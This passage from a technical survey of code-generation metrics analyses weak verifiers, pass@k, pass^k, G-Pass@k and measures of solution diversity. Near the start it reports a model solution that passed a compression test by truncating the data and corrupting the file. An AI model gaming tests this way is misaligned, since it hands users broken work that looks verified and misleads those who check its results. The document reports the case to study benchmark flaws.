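The problem persists in newer benchmarks. In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 4,487 solutions that recent models had written and that had passed the tests of five software-engineering benchmarks. For each solution, an AI agent looked for requirements in the task description that the solution might violate, and wrote tests for them. A test counted against the solution only if the benchmark's own reference solution passed it and a second agent agreed that the description required the tested behaviour. In one task, the benchmark's test checked only that one compressed file was smaller than another. A solution by Gemini 3.1 Pro passed by truncating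 the data, which corrupted the file.

In total, 34.4% of the passing solutions failed the audit. The last column of the table shows the share of wrong solutions that passed the original tests, assuming that every solution that failed those tests was wrong.

| Benchmark | Pass rate | Pass rate after audit | Passing solutions found wrong | Wrong solutions that had passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 45.7% | 25.8% | 43.5% | 27% |
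| SWE-bench Pro | 51.4% | 36.4% | 29.2% | 24% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.5% | 74.4% | 7.6% | 24% |
| All five benchmarks | 50.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% | 26% |

The tests in SWE-bench Verified and DeepSWE let through nearly the same share of wrong solutions. SWE-bench Verified's tests seem far better if one looks only at passing solutions, because a smaller share of those were wrong. That is mainly because the models solved more of its tasks.

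These corrections can only lower the pass rate, because Yao and colleagues did not check whether the tests had rejected any correct solutions. Their size also depends on how strictly one reads the task descriptions. A reduced version of the audit reused tests written for one solution on all the others for the same task. Only 49% of the solutions it rejected had also failed the full audit, and Yao and colleagues attribute this disagreement mainly to vague descriptions.

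Tests written for programming competitions do better, at least on human code. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) examined 20,375 programs that the Japanese competition site AtCoder had accepted. They counted a program as buggy only if it failed on a valid input, and they used several independent solutions to determine the expected output. One AI agent's tests exposed 589 buggy programs (2.9%), and five agents together exposed 906 (4.4%). These figures are lower bounds because the agents may have missed some bugs.

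Some tests have much cruder faults. In the code-review benchmark with the duplicated exercises, the MBPP tests defined a checking function but never called it, so 252 buggy programs passed. When the auditors added the call, all 252 failed. *CodeAssay* (2026), a benchmark for code generation, reports that its developers audited the tasks before release and found 59 test suites that accepted a demonstrably wrong program.

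Pass@1 underestimates precision when tests reject correct programs. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) reports that test suites written by language models accepted 4% to 44% of correct programs. Of 164 such suites examined more closely, 115 ran properly but expected the wrong outputs. Discarding every suite that rejected a known correct program reduced the false rejection rate from 58–92% to at most 5%, but left fewer suites.

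Mathematical answers have a similar problem, because one number can be written in many ways. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) compared several answer checkers on identical inputs. The share of answers in scientific notation that were accepted ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the checker, and two configurations of the same library gave different verdicts on 49.9% of cases. So two papers can report different pass@1 figures for the same outputs. A checker that reads only the final answer will also accept correct answers reached by faulty reasoning.

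### Verifier error grows with k

A small false-positive rate barely affects pass@1 but can dominate pass@k. If the model never solves a problem and each wrong sample passes independently with probability f, the measured pass@k is 1 − (1 − f)^k, while the true value is 0.

| Chance that a wrong sample passes | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f = 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
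| f = 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.63 |

If the verifier accepts 2% of wrong answers (f = 0.02), the measured pass@1 on an impossible problem would be 2%, which is a tolerable error in precision. The measured pass@100 would be 87%. Nearly all of this error is in the gain from pass@1 to pass@100, the proposed measure of recall.

False negatives, by contrast, can lower pass@1 much more than pass@k. If p is 0.3 and the tests reject half of the correct samples at random, pass@1 falls from 0.3 to 0.15, but pass@20 falls only from 0.999 to 0.96. More samples compensate for random rejections, but not for a test that expects the wrong output, because it rejects every correct program.

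How fast a benchmark's error grows with k depends on how false positives are spread over its problems. Suppose a model can solve none of the problems, and wrong samples pass 2% of the time on average. If every problem has f = 0.02, the measured pass@100 is 0.87. If 2% of the problems accept any program and the others accept only correct ones, pass@k is 0.02 at every k. Real benchmarks probably lie between these extremes. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites an audit by Rajan of SWE-bench Verified and R2E-Gym, another set of software tasks, in which 25% to 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted a wrong patch. On those tasks, each extra attempt is another chance to produce such a patch.

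The same errors limit what a user gains from resampling. If a developer draws programs until one passes, and the tests never reject a correct program, the one that passes is correct with probability

p / ( p + (1 − p) · f )

With p and f both at 0.02, this ceiling is 0.505, however many samples the developer draws. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* credits Stroebl and colleagues (2024) with showing that false positives set such a ceiling. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) found 28 defects in its own verifiers and reports 24 false negatives and two false positives. It notes that false negatives deny credit to correct solutions, while false positives can cap the accuracy that resampling reaches. The two false positives may therefore matter more than the 24 false negatives.

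### Consistency across samples

Even with a perfect verifier, pass@1 measures only the average success rate, so it cannot distinguish a model that solves each problem half the time from one that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Someone who can check the output and try again would prefer the first model, while a company that lets the model change customer records unsupervised would prefer the second.

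*τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, introduced a measure for the company's case. Pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks:

pass^k = E[ p^k ]

If c of n attempts at a task succeeded, the unbiased estimate of pass^k for that task is C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of groups of k attempts that contain only successes. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) recounts the result that made pass^k known, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o had a pass@1 of 61% and a pass^8 of 25% on retail tasks. If it had succeeded on every task with probability 0.61, pass^8 would have been only 2%, so its successes must have been concentrated on tasks it handled nearly every time.

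For two attempts, the relation between the measures is exact:

pass^2 = (pass@1)² + Var(p)  
pass@2 + pass^2 = 2 · pass@1

where Var(p) is the variance of p across tasks. The second line holds because the chance of at least one success plus the chance of two successes equals 2p. If two models have the same pass@1, whichever has the higher pass@2 must have the lower pass^2, by the same amount.

Li and colleagues' results on business tasks show how large the difference can be in practice. They gave each model 20 attempts per task. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3, an open-weight Chinese model, had almost the same pass@1.

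| | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi-K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 58.3% | 57.4% |
| Pass@20 | 71.0% | 93.9% |
| Tasks solved in all 20 attempts | 231 | 68 |
| Tasks solved in some attempts | 129 | 408 |
| Tasks never solved | 147 | 31 |

Kimi-K3 could solve almost every task but solved few of them reliably. On nearly three quarters of tasks, GPT-6 Astra either succeeded on every attempt or failed on every attempt. Some of the variation came from the simulated customer, whose wording changed between attempts.

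With 20 attempts per task, the unbiased estimate of pass^20 is the share of tasks solved every time, which is 45.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 13.4% for Kimi-K3. Li and colleagues report 46.9% and 17.6% because they estimate each task's success probability p as c/n, the fraction of attempts that succeed, and raise it to the 20th power. A task with 19 successes then contributes 0.36 instead of 0. This method overstates pass^k on average, but they preferred it because the unbiased estimate is zero for every task with fewer than k successes, so it can't separate models on hard tasks.

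Requiring success every time is strict, and Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?*, relax it with a threshold τ between 0 and 1. Their G-Pass@k is the chance that at least a share τ of k samples is correct:

G-Pass@k(τ) = E[ Σⱼ C(c, j) · C(n − c, k − j) / C(n, k) ], for j from ⌈τk⌉ to c

Here ⌈τk⌉ is τk rounded up to a whole number. At τ = 1, G-Pass@k is pass^k, and as τ approaches 0 it becomes pass@k. With p = 0.8 and k = 16, the chance is 0.998 that at least half the samples are correct, 0.80 that at least three quarters are, and 0.03 that all are. As k grows, G-Pass@k approaches the share of problems whose p is above τ, so measuring it at several thresholds shows how p varies across the benchmark.

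They tested this on LiveMathBench, a set of competition and examination problems, with 48 samples per problem. Mistral-Large and NuminaMath-72B had similar greedy accuracies, 41.6% and 40.8%, but the chance that 16 samples were all correct was 32.9% for Mistral-Large and 14.2% for NuminaMath-72B.

Their results also show that greedy accuracy can be several points below pass@1. The average of G-Pass@16 over the thresholds 1/16, 2/16 and so on up to 1 equals pass@1, because the expected number of correct samples is the sum of the probabilities of getting at least one, at least two, and so on up to 16. A version of Qwen-32B trained on the outputs of DeepSeek R1 scored 81.2% at τ = 0.5 and averaged 69.7% over the eight higher thresholds. Its scores at lower thresholds can't be below 81.2%, so its pass@1 was at least 75%, compared with a greedy accuracy of 67.7%.

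Pass^k and G-Pass@k are averages over problems. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) points out that they can hide changes on individual tasks. A new version of an agent may become reliable on some tasks and unreliable on others while its pass^k stays the same. The paper therefore adds statistical tests that compare repeated runs task by task.

False positives affect these measures less than they affect pass@k, because a wrongly accepted sample counts only if the other k − 1 samples also pass. False negatives affect them more as k grows, because rejecting one correct sample fails the whole set. If a verifier rejects 2% of correct outputs at random, a model that never makes a mistake has a measured pass@1 of 0.98 and a measured pass^20 of 0.67.

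## The gain from pass@1 to pass@k as a measure of recall

Verine and colleagues measured recall on programming tasks with the gain, which is pass@100 minus pass@1, because the improvement from extra samples "depends largely on the diversity of the code samples". Extra attempts can help only if the model varies its programs, since a different program may work where the first one failed. *D-Models and E-Models* (2026), a study of how closely models' sampling matches a requested distribution, similarly treats the gap between pass@5 and pass@1 as a sign of diverse code.

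Kruszewski and colleagues had a similar aim but used pass@256 itself as their measure of coverage. They trained a model to write proofs in Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step, and argued that a prover needs varied attempts because some hard theorems may be solvable only through rare derivations.

Pass@1 and pass@k depend only on how often the verifier accepts a sample, not on comparisons between correct answers. Any information they carry about recall therefore has to come from those acceptance rates.

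### Calculating the gain

Verine and colleagues draw n samples for each problem, with n at least k, and count the c samples that pass the tests. The precision is the average of c/n over the problems. To get the recall, they average Chen and colleagues' unbiased estimate of pass@k over the problems and subtract the precision.

The table shows what a single problem contributes when n is 200 and k is 100.

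| Samples that pass, out of 200 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.045 | 0.500 | 1 |
| Pass@100 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.751 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1 |
| Gain | 0 | 0.495 | 0.741 | 0.953 | 0.500 | 0 |

A problem that the model solved once in 200 attempts adds almost as much to measured recall as one it solved 100 times. It adds 0.495 even if the one passing program was wrong and the tests were too weak to catch it. Problems that the model always solves or never solves add nothing.

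### The gain on a single problem

If each sample solves a problem with probability p, the expected gain is

1 − (1 − p)^k − p = (1 − p) · (1 − (1 − p)^(k − 1))

The right-hand side is the probability that the first sample fails multiplied by the probability that at least one of the other k − 1 succeeds. The gain is therefore the probability that resampling solves a problem the first sample did not. It is zero at p = 0, where every sample fails, and at p = 1, where the first sample always succeeds.

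The gain peaks at p = 1 − k^(−1/(k − 1)), where its derivative is zero, and its maximum is k^(−1/(k − 1)) · (1 − 1/k).

| k | p at the peak | Gain at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 10 | 0.226 | 0.697 |
| 100 | 0.045 | 0.945 |
| 256 | 0.022 | 0.975 |

The gain from pass@1 to pass@100, taken as a measure of recall, is highest (0.945) for a problem that the model solves about once in 22 attempts. If the model then learns to solve it half the time, the gain drops to 0.5.

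Pass@k has no such peak because it keeps rising until p reaches 1. On any problem where p is above the peak, the two measures of coverage, pass@k and the gain, therefore move in opposite directions as p changes. At k = 100, this applies to every problem the model solves in more than 4.5% of samples.

The formula depends on the model only through p, the model's precision on that problem, so on a single problem this recall is a function of precision. Two models with the same pass@1 can have different gains only if their success rates are distributed differently across problems.

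### The spread of difficulty

The gain is a concave function of p, meaning that its graph bends downwards everywhere. Jensen's inequality, a general result about averages of such functions, then implies that the average gain is at most the gain at the average p:

gain ≤ (1 − pass@1) − (1 − pass@1)^k

The two sides are equal when every problem has the same p, so at a fixed pass@1 the gain is largest in that case. The gain is zero when the model always solves some problems and never solves the rest. The three cases below all have a pass@1 of 0.5.

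| Success rates across the benchmark | Gain at k = 10 | Gain at k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 on every problem | 0.499 | 0.500 |
| p spread evenly between 0 and 1 | 0.409 | 0.490 |
| p = 1 on half the problems, 0 on the rest | 0 | 0 |

At k = 2 the relation is exact:

gain = pass@1 · (1 − pass@1) − Var(p) = pass@1 − pass^2

Here Var(p) is the variance of p across problems, and pass^2 is the chance that two attempts both succeed. The gain from pass@1 to pass@2 therefore equals the drop from pass@1 to pass^2, which a developer who needs the model to work every time would count as a fault.

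The same tension appears at larger k. In Li and colleagues' tests on business tasks, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 had nearly equal pass@1, but the gain from pass@1 to pass@20 was 12.7 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra and 36.5 for Kimi-K3. By this measure, Kimi-K3 would have far more recall, although it was the less reliable of the two and part of its gain may have come from changes in the simulated customer's wording rather than variety in its own outputs.

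An appendix to *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) uses a small example to show how much the spread of success rates across problems matters. On a hypothetical benchmark of three problems, an uneven model has success rates of 0.001, 0.7 and 0.9, and a steadier model has rates of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25.

| | Pass@1 | Pass@5 | Gain at 5 | Pass@100 | Gain at 100 |
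|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven model | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| Steadier model | 0.13 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.86 |

With enough attempts, the steadier model solves every problem, while the uneven one still fails its hardest. The paper reports that the steadier model's pass@k overtakes the uneven model's at roughly k = 20, but the formula gives k = 11. The steadier model has the higher gain at every k from 2 upwards, even though it solves fewer problems than the uneven model up to k = 10.

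### Different programs, same gain

These calculations do not depend on whether the correct programs differ from one another. Suppose that, on every problem, a model writes the same correct program half the time and the same wrong program otherwise. Its gain at k = 10 is 0.499, even though it produces only one correct program for each problem. A model that always writes a correct program, and can write a hundred different ones for each problem, has a gain of zero.

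In the colouring puzzle, the narrow model and the even model each give a valid answer 80% of the time, so both have a gain of 0.2 at k = 100, although their recalls on the precision-recall curve at λ = 1 are 0.34 and 0.80 respectively. A model that matches the reference perfectly, giving each of the six valid colourings with probability 1/6, has a recall of 1 on the curve but a gain of 0.

Verine and colleagues measure recall more directly on another task, in which a small model writes multiplications of two-digit numbers, keeping only the remainder after division by 97. They count the different pairs of factors among the model's correct answers. A model that wrote only "10 × 10 = 3" would score poorly on that count, and one that produced every pair without a mistake would score perfectly. Both models would have a pass@1 of 1 and a gain of 0. "Recall" therefore means coverage of correct answers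 in the multiplication results, but the gain from pass@1 to pass@k in the code results.

A large gain implies that the samples vary. Two samples must differ if one passes and the other fails, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). At k = 2 the gain is p(1 − p), so it is at most half the probability that two samples differ, and it is zero if the samples never differ. But a small gain is compatible with any amount of variety, and even a large gain shows only that some samples pass and others fail, which could happen with a single correct program and a single wrong one.

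The argument so far assumes independent samples. Suppose a problem has two plausible approaches, only one of which works, and the model picks one at random. With independent attempts, pass@1 is 0.5 and pass@2 is 0.75. If the second attempt always uses the approach the first did not, pass@1 is still 0.5 but pass@2 is 1, so the gain doubles from 0.25 to 0.5 only because the attempts differ. Some search methods make attempts depend on one another in this way. PlanSearch, the method in *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation*, has the model search over natural-language plans before it writes code, and samples from one run are not independent. The paper acknowledges that this slightly biases the usual pass@k estimator in theory, but suggests that the bias matters little in practice. For such methods the gain can reflect differences between attempts, whereas for plain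 repeated sampling, which Verine and colleagues used, it depends only on p.

This limitation matters most for strong models. When correctness is close to saturation, the gain is near zero for every model, whether or not it has collapsed. In that range, d'Aliberti and colleagues could still detect mode collapse using PCMD, the chance that two correct samples belong to different solution modes.

### The built-in trade-off

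Pass@k cannot exceed 1, so the gain cannot exceed 1 − pass@1. A model with a precision of 0.9 can have a recall of at most 0.1 by this measure, however many different solutions it can generate. With unlimited samples, an untruncated model would solve every problem, so this recall would equal 1 − precision.

A plot of the gain against pass@1 is therefore likely to slope downwards whatever the models are like, so a downward slope is not evidence of a trade-off between precision and recall. Such a trade-off can still occur, for example when a model avoids rare solutions because it often gets them wrong.

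The ceiling also means that damaging a model can raise its measured recall. If a model has p = 0.8 on every problem and we replace a random half of its outputs with blank pages, p falls to 0.4 and the gain at k = 100 rises from 0.2 to 0.6. The damaged model cannot write any program that the original could not. Its pass@100 is still almost exactly 1, because 100 attempts almost certainly include a correct one.

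Above the peak, each percentage point of pass@1 that a model loses adds nearly a point to its recall as measured by the gain, as long as the model still solves the same problems within k attempts. If an experiment reports only precision and gain, this can look like a trade of accuracy for coverage when the model has only become less accurate.

### The MathQA-Python results

Verine and colleagues' own results contain an example. They fine-tuned Olmo-1B, a small open model, on MathQA-Python with the ordinary training loss and, separately, with three losses designed to raise recall. Trunc-R trains only on the examples to which the model currently assigns the lowest probability. c-Div gives extra weight to tokens to which the model assigns low probability, and λ-PR leaves out tokens whose probability is already above a threshold. They also tested two of these losses on Llama-Alpaca, a version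 of Llama 3.1-8B trained to follow general instructions.

The fourth column shows pass@100, the sum of pass@1 and the gain. The last column shows the gain divided by its maximum, 1 − pass@1.

| Model and loss | Pass@1 (precision) | Gain (recall) | Pass@100 | Gain ÷ ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-1B, ordinary | 42.0% | 36.6 | 78.6% | 0.63 |
| Olmo-1B, Trunc-R | 29.8% | 43.3 | 73.1% | 0.62 |
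| Olmo-1B, c-Div | 30.1% | 46.1 | 76.2% | 0.66 |
| Olmo-1B, λ-PR | 6.4% | 48.1 | 54.5% | 0.51 |
| Llama-Alpaca, ordinary | 8.8% | 39.0 | 47.8% | 0.43 |
| Llama-Alpaca, c-Div | 8.2% | 43.4 | 51.6% | 0.47 |
| Llama-Alpaca, λ-PR | 8.3% | 42.1 | 50.4% | 0.46 |

*Gains are in percentage points. Verine and colleagues sampled from Olmo-1B at a temperature of 1 and from Llama-Alpaca at 0.5.*

Verine and colleagues report that their losses improve recall, and the gain from pass@1 to pass@100 rises in all five comparisons. But pass@100 itself rises only for Llama-Alpaca. For Olmo-1B, it falls with every new loss, and it falls most with λ-PR, which has the highest recall in the table. The λ-PR model's recall rose by 11.5 points while its pass@1 fell by 35.6 points. With 100 attempts at each problem, it would solve 24 fewer problems out of every 100 than the ordinary model.

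The λ-PR result also shows how the spread of difficulty across problems affects pass@k. If that model had solved every problem with the same probability, 6.4%, its pass@100 would have been 99.9%. Its actual pass@100 was 54.5%, so its successes must have been concentrated on some problems, and it must have had almost no chance of solving many others.

The Llama-Alpaca results are better evidence for the new losses. Pass@100 rose by 3.8 points with c-Div and 2.6 points with λ-PR, while pass@1 changed by at most 0.6 points. The ceiling on the gain therefore barely moved, and the extra gain came from problems that the ordinary model was less likely to solve in 100 attempts. In general, the change in the gain equals the change in pass@k minus the change in pass@1, so the gain and pass@k change by similar amounts when pass@1 barely changes. They differ most when a training method has a large effect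 on precision, which is where a separate measure of recall would be most useful.

### Comparing the gain with measured diversity

If the gain depends largely on diversity, the two should rise and fall together. Three of the researchers behind the original proposal later collected data that can test this. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues (2026) point out that pass@k cannot distinguish a model that keeps producing near-duplicates from one that covers many different implementations. They therefore added a separate measure of diversity based on JPlag, a code plagiarism detector that compares the structure of two programs and is largely insensitive to changes in variable names, formatting or comments. JPlag diversity is one minus the average similarity over all pairs of sampled programs.

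They trained three open models on three programming benchmarks with four kinds of reward. They then drew 200 samples per problem and compared each trained model with its base model on 2,745 prompts in total. The plain reward credits every correct program. The pass@k reward credits a program only if its group of samples would have failed without it, and PKPO averages this credit over all groups of k samples. The fourth reward is the plain reward plus a bonus for low JPlag similarity.

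| Reward | Change in pass@1 | Change in pass@100 | Change in gain | Change in JPlag diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | +9.5 | +10.6 | +1.1 | −0.046 |
| Pass@k | +4.5 | +12.4 | +7.9 | +0.123 |
| PKPO | +7.2 | +15.5 | +8.3 | +0.083 |
| Plain plus JPlag | +16.4 | +17.3 | +0.9 | +0.298 |

*Pass rates and gains are in percentage points. The change in gain is the difference between the two columns before it.*

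The first three rows fit the proposal fairly well. The pass@k and PKPO rewards raised the gain much more than the plain reward did, and they raised diversity, which the plain reward slightly lowered. The last row contradicts the proposal. The JPlag reward raised both diversity and pass@100 the most, but it had the smallest effect on the gain because pass@1 rose almost as much as pass@100. Ranking the four methods by the gain would put JPlag last for recall, just behind the plain reward, which lowered diversity.

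The individual result for Qwen3-8B on MBPP is more extreme. The JPlag reward roughly tripled JPlag diversity, from 0.305 to 0.927, and raised pass@1 by 10.9 points to 90.0% and pass@10 by 10.5 points to 98.5%. The gain from pass@1 to pass@10 fell from 8.9 points to 8.5. Nine in ten samples were correct, so most pairs consisted of two correct programs, and the extra diversity can't have come mainly from wrong ones.

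JPlag diversity is also limited as evidence of recall. It includes incorrect programs, and two programs with different structures may implement the same algorithm. These results therefore show that the gain can fail to track one reasonable measure of diversity, but not how much of the set of correct programs any of the models covered.

*Is Functional Correctness Enough to Evaluate Code Language Models?* (2024) reports a related pattern on HumanEval, where models trained to follow instructions had a noticeably higher pass@1 than their base models but no matching rise in pass@10, so the gain shrank. The paper treats this as a sign that instruction training makes the code less varied, which may well be right, but the shrinking gain cannot establish it. If training raised p from 0.4 to 0.7 on every problem, pass@10 would rise only from 0.994 to 1.000 and the gain would fall from 0.59 to 0.30,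 even if the model's programs had become more varied. The paper's score for the similarity of ten samples is better evidence. The paper also compares functional correctness with similarity among the correct programs. In that comparison, StarCoder2-I, the instruction-trained version of an open code model, may be less likely to produce correct code but can produce a wider range of correct solutions.

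### Possible repairs

One way to remove the built-in trade-off is to compare models only at the same pass@1. Verine and colleagues did this for some of their models by adjusting the temperature. They raised the ordinary Olmo-1B's temperature to 1.6, where its gain was highest, and compared it with the c-Div model at temperature 1.

| Model | Loss | Temperature | Pass@1 | Gain | Pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
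| Olmo-1B | Ordinary | 1.6 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Olmo-1B | c-Div | 1 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Llama-Alpaca | Ordinary | 1 | 0.067 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Llama-Alpaca | c-Div | 0.8 | 0.087 | 0.49 | 0.58 |

At these settings, c-Div has a higher pass@100 for both models. In another comparison, at the highest precision the ordinary Llama-Alpaca could reach, both versions had a pass@1 of 0.10, and the gain was 0.10 with the ordinary loss and 0.14 with c-Div. Because pass@1 was equal, the ceiling cannot explain c-Div's larger gain.

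For Olmo-1B, however, matching the c-Div model's pass@1 made the ordinary model solve fewer problems in 100 attempts. Raising its temperature from 1 to 1.6 increased its gain from 36.6 points to 47, but lowered its pass@1 from 42.0% to about 20% and its pass@100 from 78.6% to 67%. At a temperature of 1, the ordinary model also had a higher pass@100 than the c-Div model. A more useful comparison would lower the c-Div model's temperature until its pass@1 reached 42%, but the table compares the two models at a pass@1 of about 20%.

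The sizes of the differences are also uncertain. The c-Div model at a temperature of 1 has a pass@1 of 30.1% and a gain of 46.1 points in one of the paper's tables, but 21% and 50 points in another. Its implied pass@100 therefore differs by five points between the tables, more than the four-point advantage over the heated ordinary model.

Matching models on pass@1 fixes the comparison of their gains, but it makes the gain redundant. When two models have the same pass@1, the difference between their gains equals the difference between their pass@k values, so pass@k alone would rank them in the same order. That order may also depend on the pass@1 value at which the models are matched.

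Dividing the gain by its maximum, 1 − pass@1, looks more promising because it allows comparisons between models of different precision. The result is the probability that at least one of k − 1 further attempts succeeds, given that a first attempt at a random problem has failed. On a single problem it equals pass@(k − 1), so it rises with the success probability p over the whole range.

Across a benchmark, though, this ratio weights each problem in proportion to the model's failure rate on it, so the weights change when the model gets worse. Suppose a model solves half the problems with probability 0.8 and can never solve the rest. Its pass@1 is 0.4, its pass@100 is 0.5, and the ratio is 0.1/0.6, or 0.17. Replacing half of its outputs with blank ones lowers pass@1 to 0.2 and leaves pass@100 at 0.5, so the ratio rises to 0.3/0.8, or 0.38. A worse model can therefore still get a higher recall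 score, because a larger share of its failures are on problems it can solve. In the MathQA-Python table, the ratio correctly ranks λ-PR last among the Olmo-1B models, but it ranks c-Div above ordinary training even though c-Div has a lower pass@100.

Using pass@k alone, as Kruszewski and colleagues do, avoids this fault, because pass@k can't increase when p falls on every problem. Pass@k and the gain can rank models differently. In their Lean experiments, the base model had a pass@1 of 55.3% and a pass@256 of 86.5%, while a version trained with one of their methods had 62.0% and 88.5%. The trained model has wider coverage if measured by pass@256, but the base model does if measured by the gain, which is 31.2 points for the base model and 26.5 for the trained one.

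The gain is biased against precise models, while pass@k is biased towards them. Pass@k can never be lower than pass@1, so a precise model automatically gets a high coverage score, even if it always writes the same program. Neither metric measures how many different correct answers a model produces. Reporting pass@1 and pass@k together avoids both biases, because readers can then see whether a larger gain came from solving more problems or from failing more often at the first attempt.

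### Problems within reach of a larger budget

The gain from pass@1 to pass@k is exactly the expected share of problems that one attempt would miss but k attempts would solve, which is narrower than recall. At k = 100, a problem contributes more than 0.5 to the gain only if the model solves it between about once in 140 attempts and once in two. With the ordinary Olmo-1B on MathQA-Python, a developer with reliable tests could expect to solve about 37 more problems out of every 100 by allowing 100 attempts instead of one. That figure helps in deciding whether the extra computation is worthwhile, and pass@100 alone doesn't provide it.

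We can also treat the gain as a kind of recall if the items to retrieve are problems rather than programs. A programmer usually needs only one working program, so it is reasonable to treat all correct programs for a problem as interchangeable and to count a problem as retrieved once the model solves it. Pass@k is then the share of problems the model retrieves within k attempts, and the gain is the part of that share that depends on having more than one attempt.

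Verine and colleagues' use of the gain fits this reading. They wanted to know how temperature and training losses affect a model's results over many attempts, including on the difficult problems of CodeContests. When a model rarely solves a problem at the first attempt, pass@1 is small, so it barely limits the gain, and the gain nearly equals pass@100. The Llama-Alpaca results are close to this case, and there the gain and pass@100 favour the same losses. For Olmo-1B, which solved 42% of the exercises at the first attempt, the gain does not approximate pass@100.

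## Counting distinct correct solutions

Neither pass@k nor the gain counts the different correct answers a model gives to one problem. Counting them requires a rule for when two correct outputs are the same solution. A solution mode is a class of correct outputs that count as one solution under the chosen rule.

The count can depend heavily on the rule for deciding which solutions are distinct. Suppose a model writes five correct programs that sort a list: two bubble sorts that differ only in variable names, a recursive quicksort, an iterative quicksort and a call to Python's built-in sort. Treating any difference in the text as a new solution gives five, ignoring variable names gives four, grouping by algorithm gives three, and comparing only the sorted lists gives one.

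### Text, structure, algorithm or result

The simplest rule compares the words of two programs, but renaming the variables can make it count the same solution twice. Le Bronnec and colleagues show this with programs that find the largest value in a mixed list. Two programs with the same structure but different names had a word overlap of 0.45, while two with different structures had 0.56. JPlag, the plagiarism detector they used to measure diversity, gave the first pair a similarity of 1.00 and the second 0.68.

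Comparing programs by structure works better than comparing their text, but it can still treat two versions of one algorithm as different, or two algorithms that look alike as the same. In *Rethinking Code Similarity for Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs*, Zhang and Lu (2026) collected pairs of programs to test how well different measures handle these cases. The table shows the average similarity, from 0 to 1, for three kinds of pair that produce the same results. A measure of algorithmic similarity should give its highest score to the pairs in the middle column.

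| Basis of comparison | Similar text, different steps (matrix multiplication with reordered loops) | Different text, same steps (recursive and iterative depth-first search) | Different text, different steps (quicksort and bubble sort) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word sequences (BLEU) | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| Syntax tree | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Neural embedding (Qwen3) | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Final outputs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
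| Intermediate steps (BehaveSim) | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.46 |

Only BehaveSim, Zhang and Lu's own method, gets the order right. It runs both programs, records the partial solutions each one builds, and aligns the two sequences. Its success on these pairs is unsurprising, since they chose the pairs using the same idea of behaviour that the method measures. It works only for algorithms that build a solution step by step.

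Another option is to ask a language model whether two programs use the same algorithm. In *Is Functional Correctness Enough to Evaluate Code Language Models?*, GPT-4 rated the similarity of 100 pairs of programs from 1 to 5, and 15 graduate students rated them without guidelines. GPT-4's ratings correlated with the students' at 0.77, compared with 0.55 for a detector that compares words and 0.52 for a neural embedding.

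Model judges can be inconsistent, however. *How Diversely Can Language Models Solve Problems?* (Lee, Chon and colleagues, 2025) used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the judge. One problem asks for the number of three-digit passwords that use the digits 1 to N. The judge correctly treated computing N³ as different from listing every password and counting them, but it treated another program, which lists the passwords with a library function, as the same as computing N³.

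People disagree about such cases too. When Lee and colleagues asked human raters to check the judge's decisions, the raters accepted 91% of them for programs with similar text but only 72% for programs with very different text. The raters agreed only weakly with each other on the second group, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.25 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Some raters thought breadth-first and depth-first search follow the same logic, whereas Zhang and Lu treat them as clearly different algorithms.

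d'Aliberti and colleagues avoid judges by using tasks where the verifier itself can identify the solution. For each output, it returns either a failure or a label for the solution mode, such as the list of colours in a graph colouring. This check is cheap and gives the same verdict every time, but someone still has to decide which differences matter when designing the task.

### Algorithms in generated code

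Lee and colleagues counted algorithms by clustering. They picked a correct program at random, put every program that the judge considered the same into its cluster, and repeated this with the remaining programs. If a problem has N correct programs and the i-th cluster contains sᵢ of them, the expected number of algorithms among K randomly chosen correct programs is

DA@K = Σᵢ [ 1 − C(N − sᵢ, K) / C(N, K) ]

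This is Chen and colleagues' pass@k estimator applied to each cluster and summed. Lee and colleagues also compute an effective number of algorithms, exp(−Σᵢ qᵢ ln qᵢ), where qᵢ is the share of programs in cluster i. The effective number is 2 if the programs are split evenly between two algorithms, and close to 1 if nearly all of them use the same one.

They applied both measures to APPS, a set of programming problems from competition and teaching sites. The table covers the introductory problems from AtCoder.

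| Source of programs | Pass@10 | Effective number of algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, base model | 0.67 | 1.65 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B, instruction-tuned | 0.88 | 1.55 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 1.22 |
| Human programmers | – | 2.08 |

On these problems, the models that solved more used fewer algorithms. This did not hold on introductory problems from Codeforces, another competition site, where the 33B model solved far more problems than the 6.7B base model and also had a higher effective number (1.72 versus 1.38). On both sites, people used more algorithms than any of the models.

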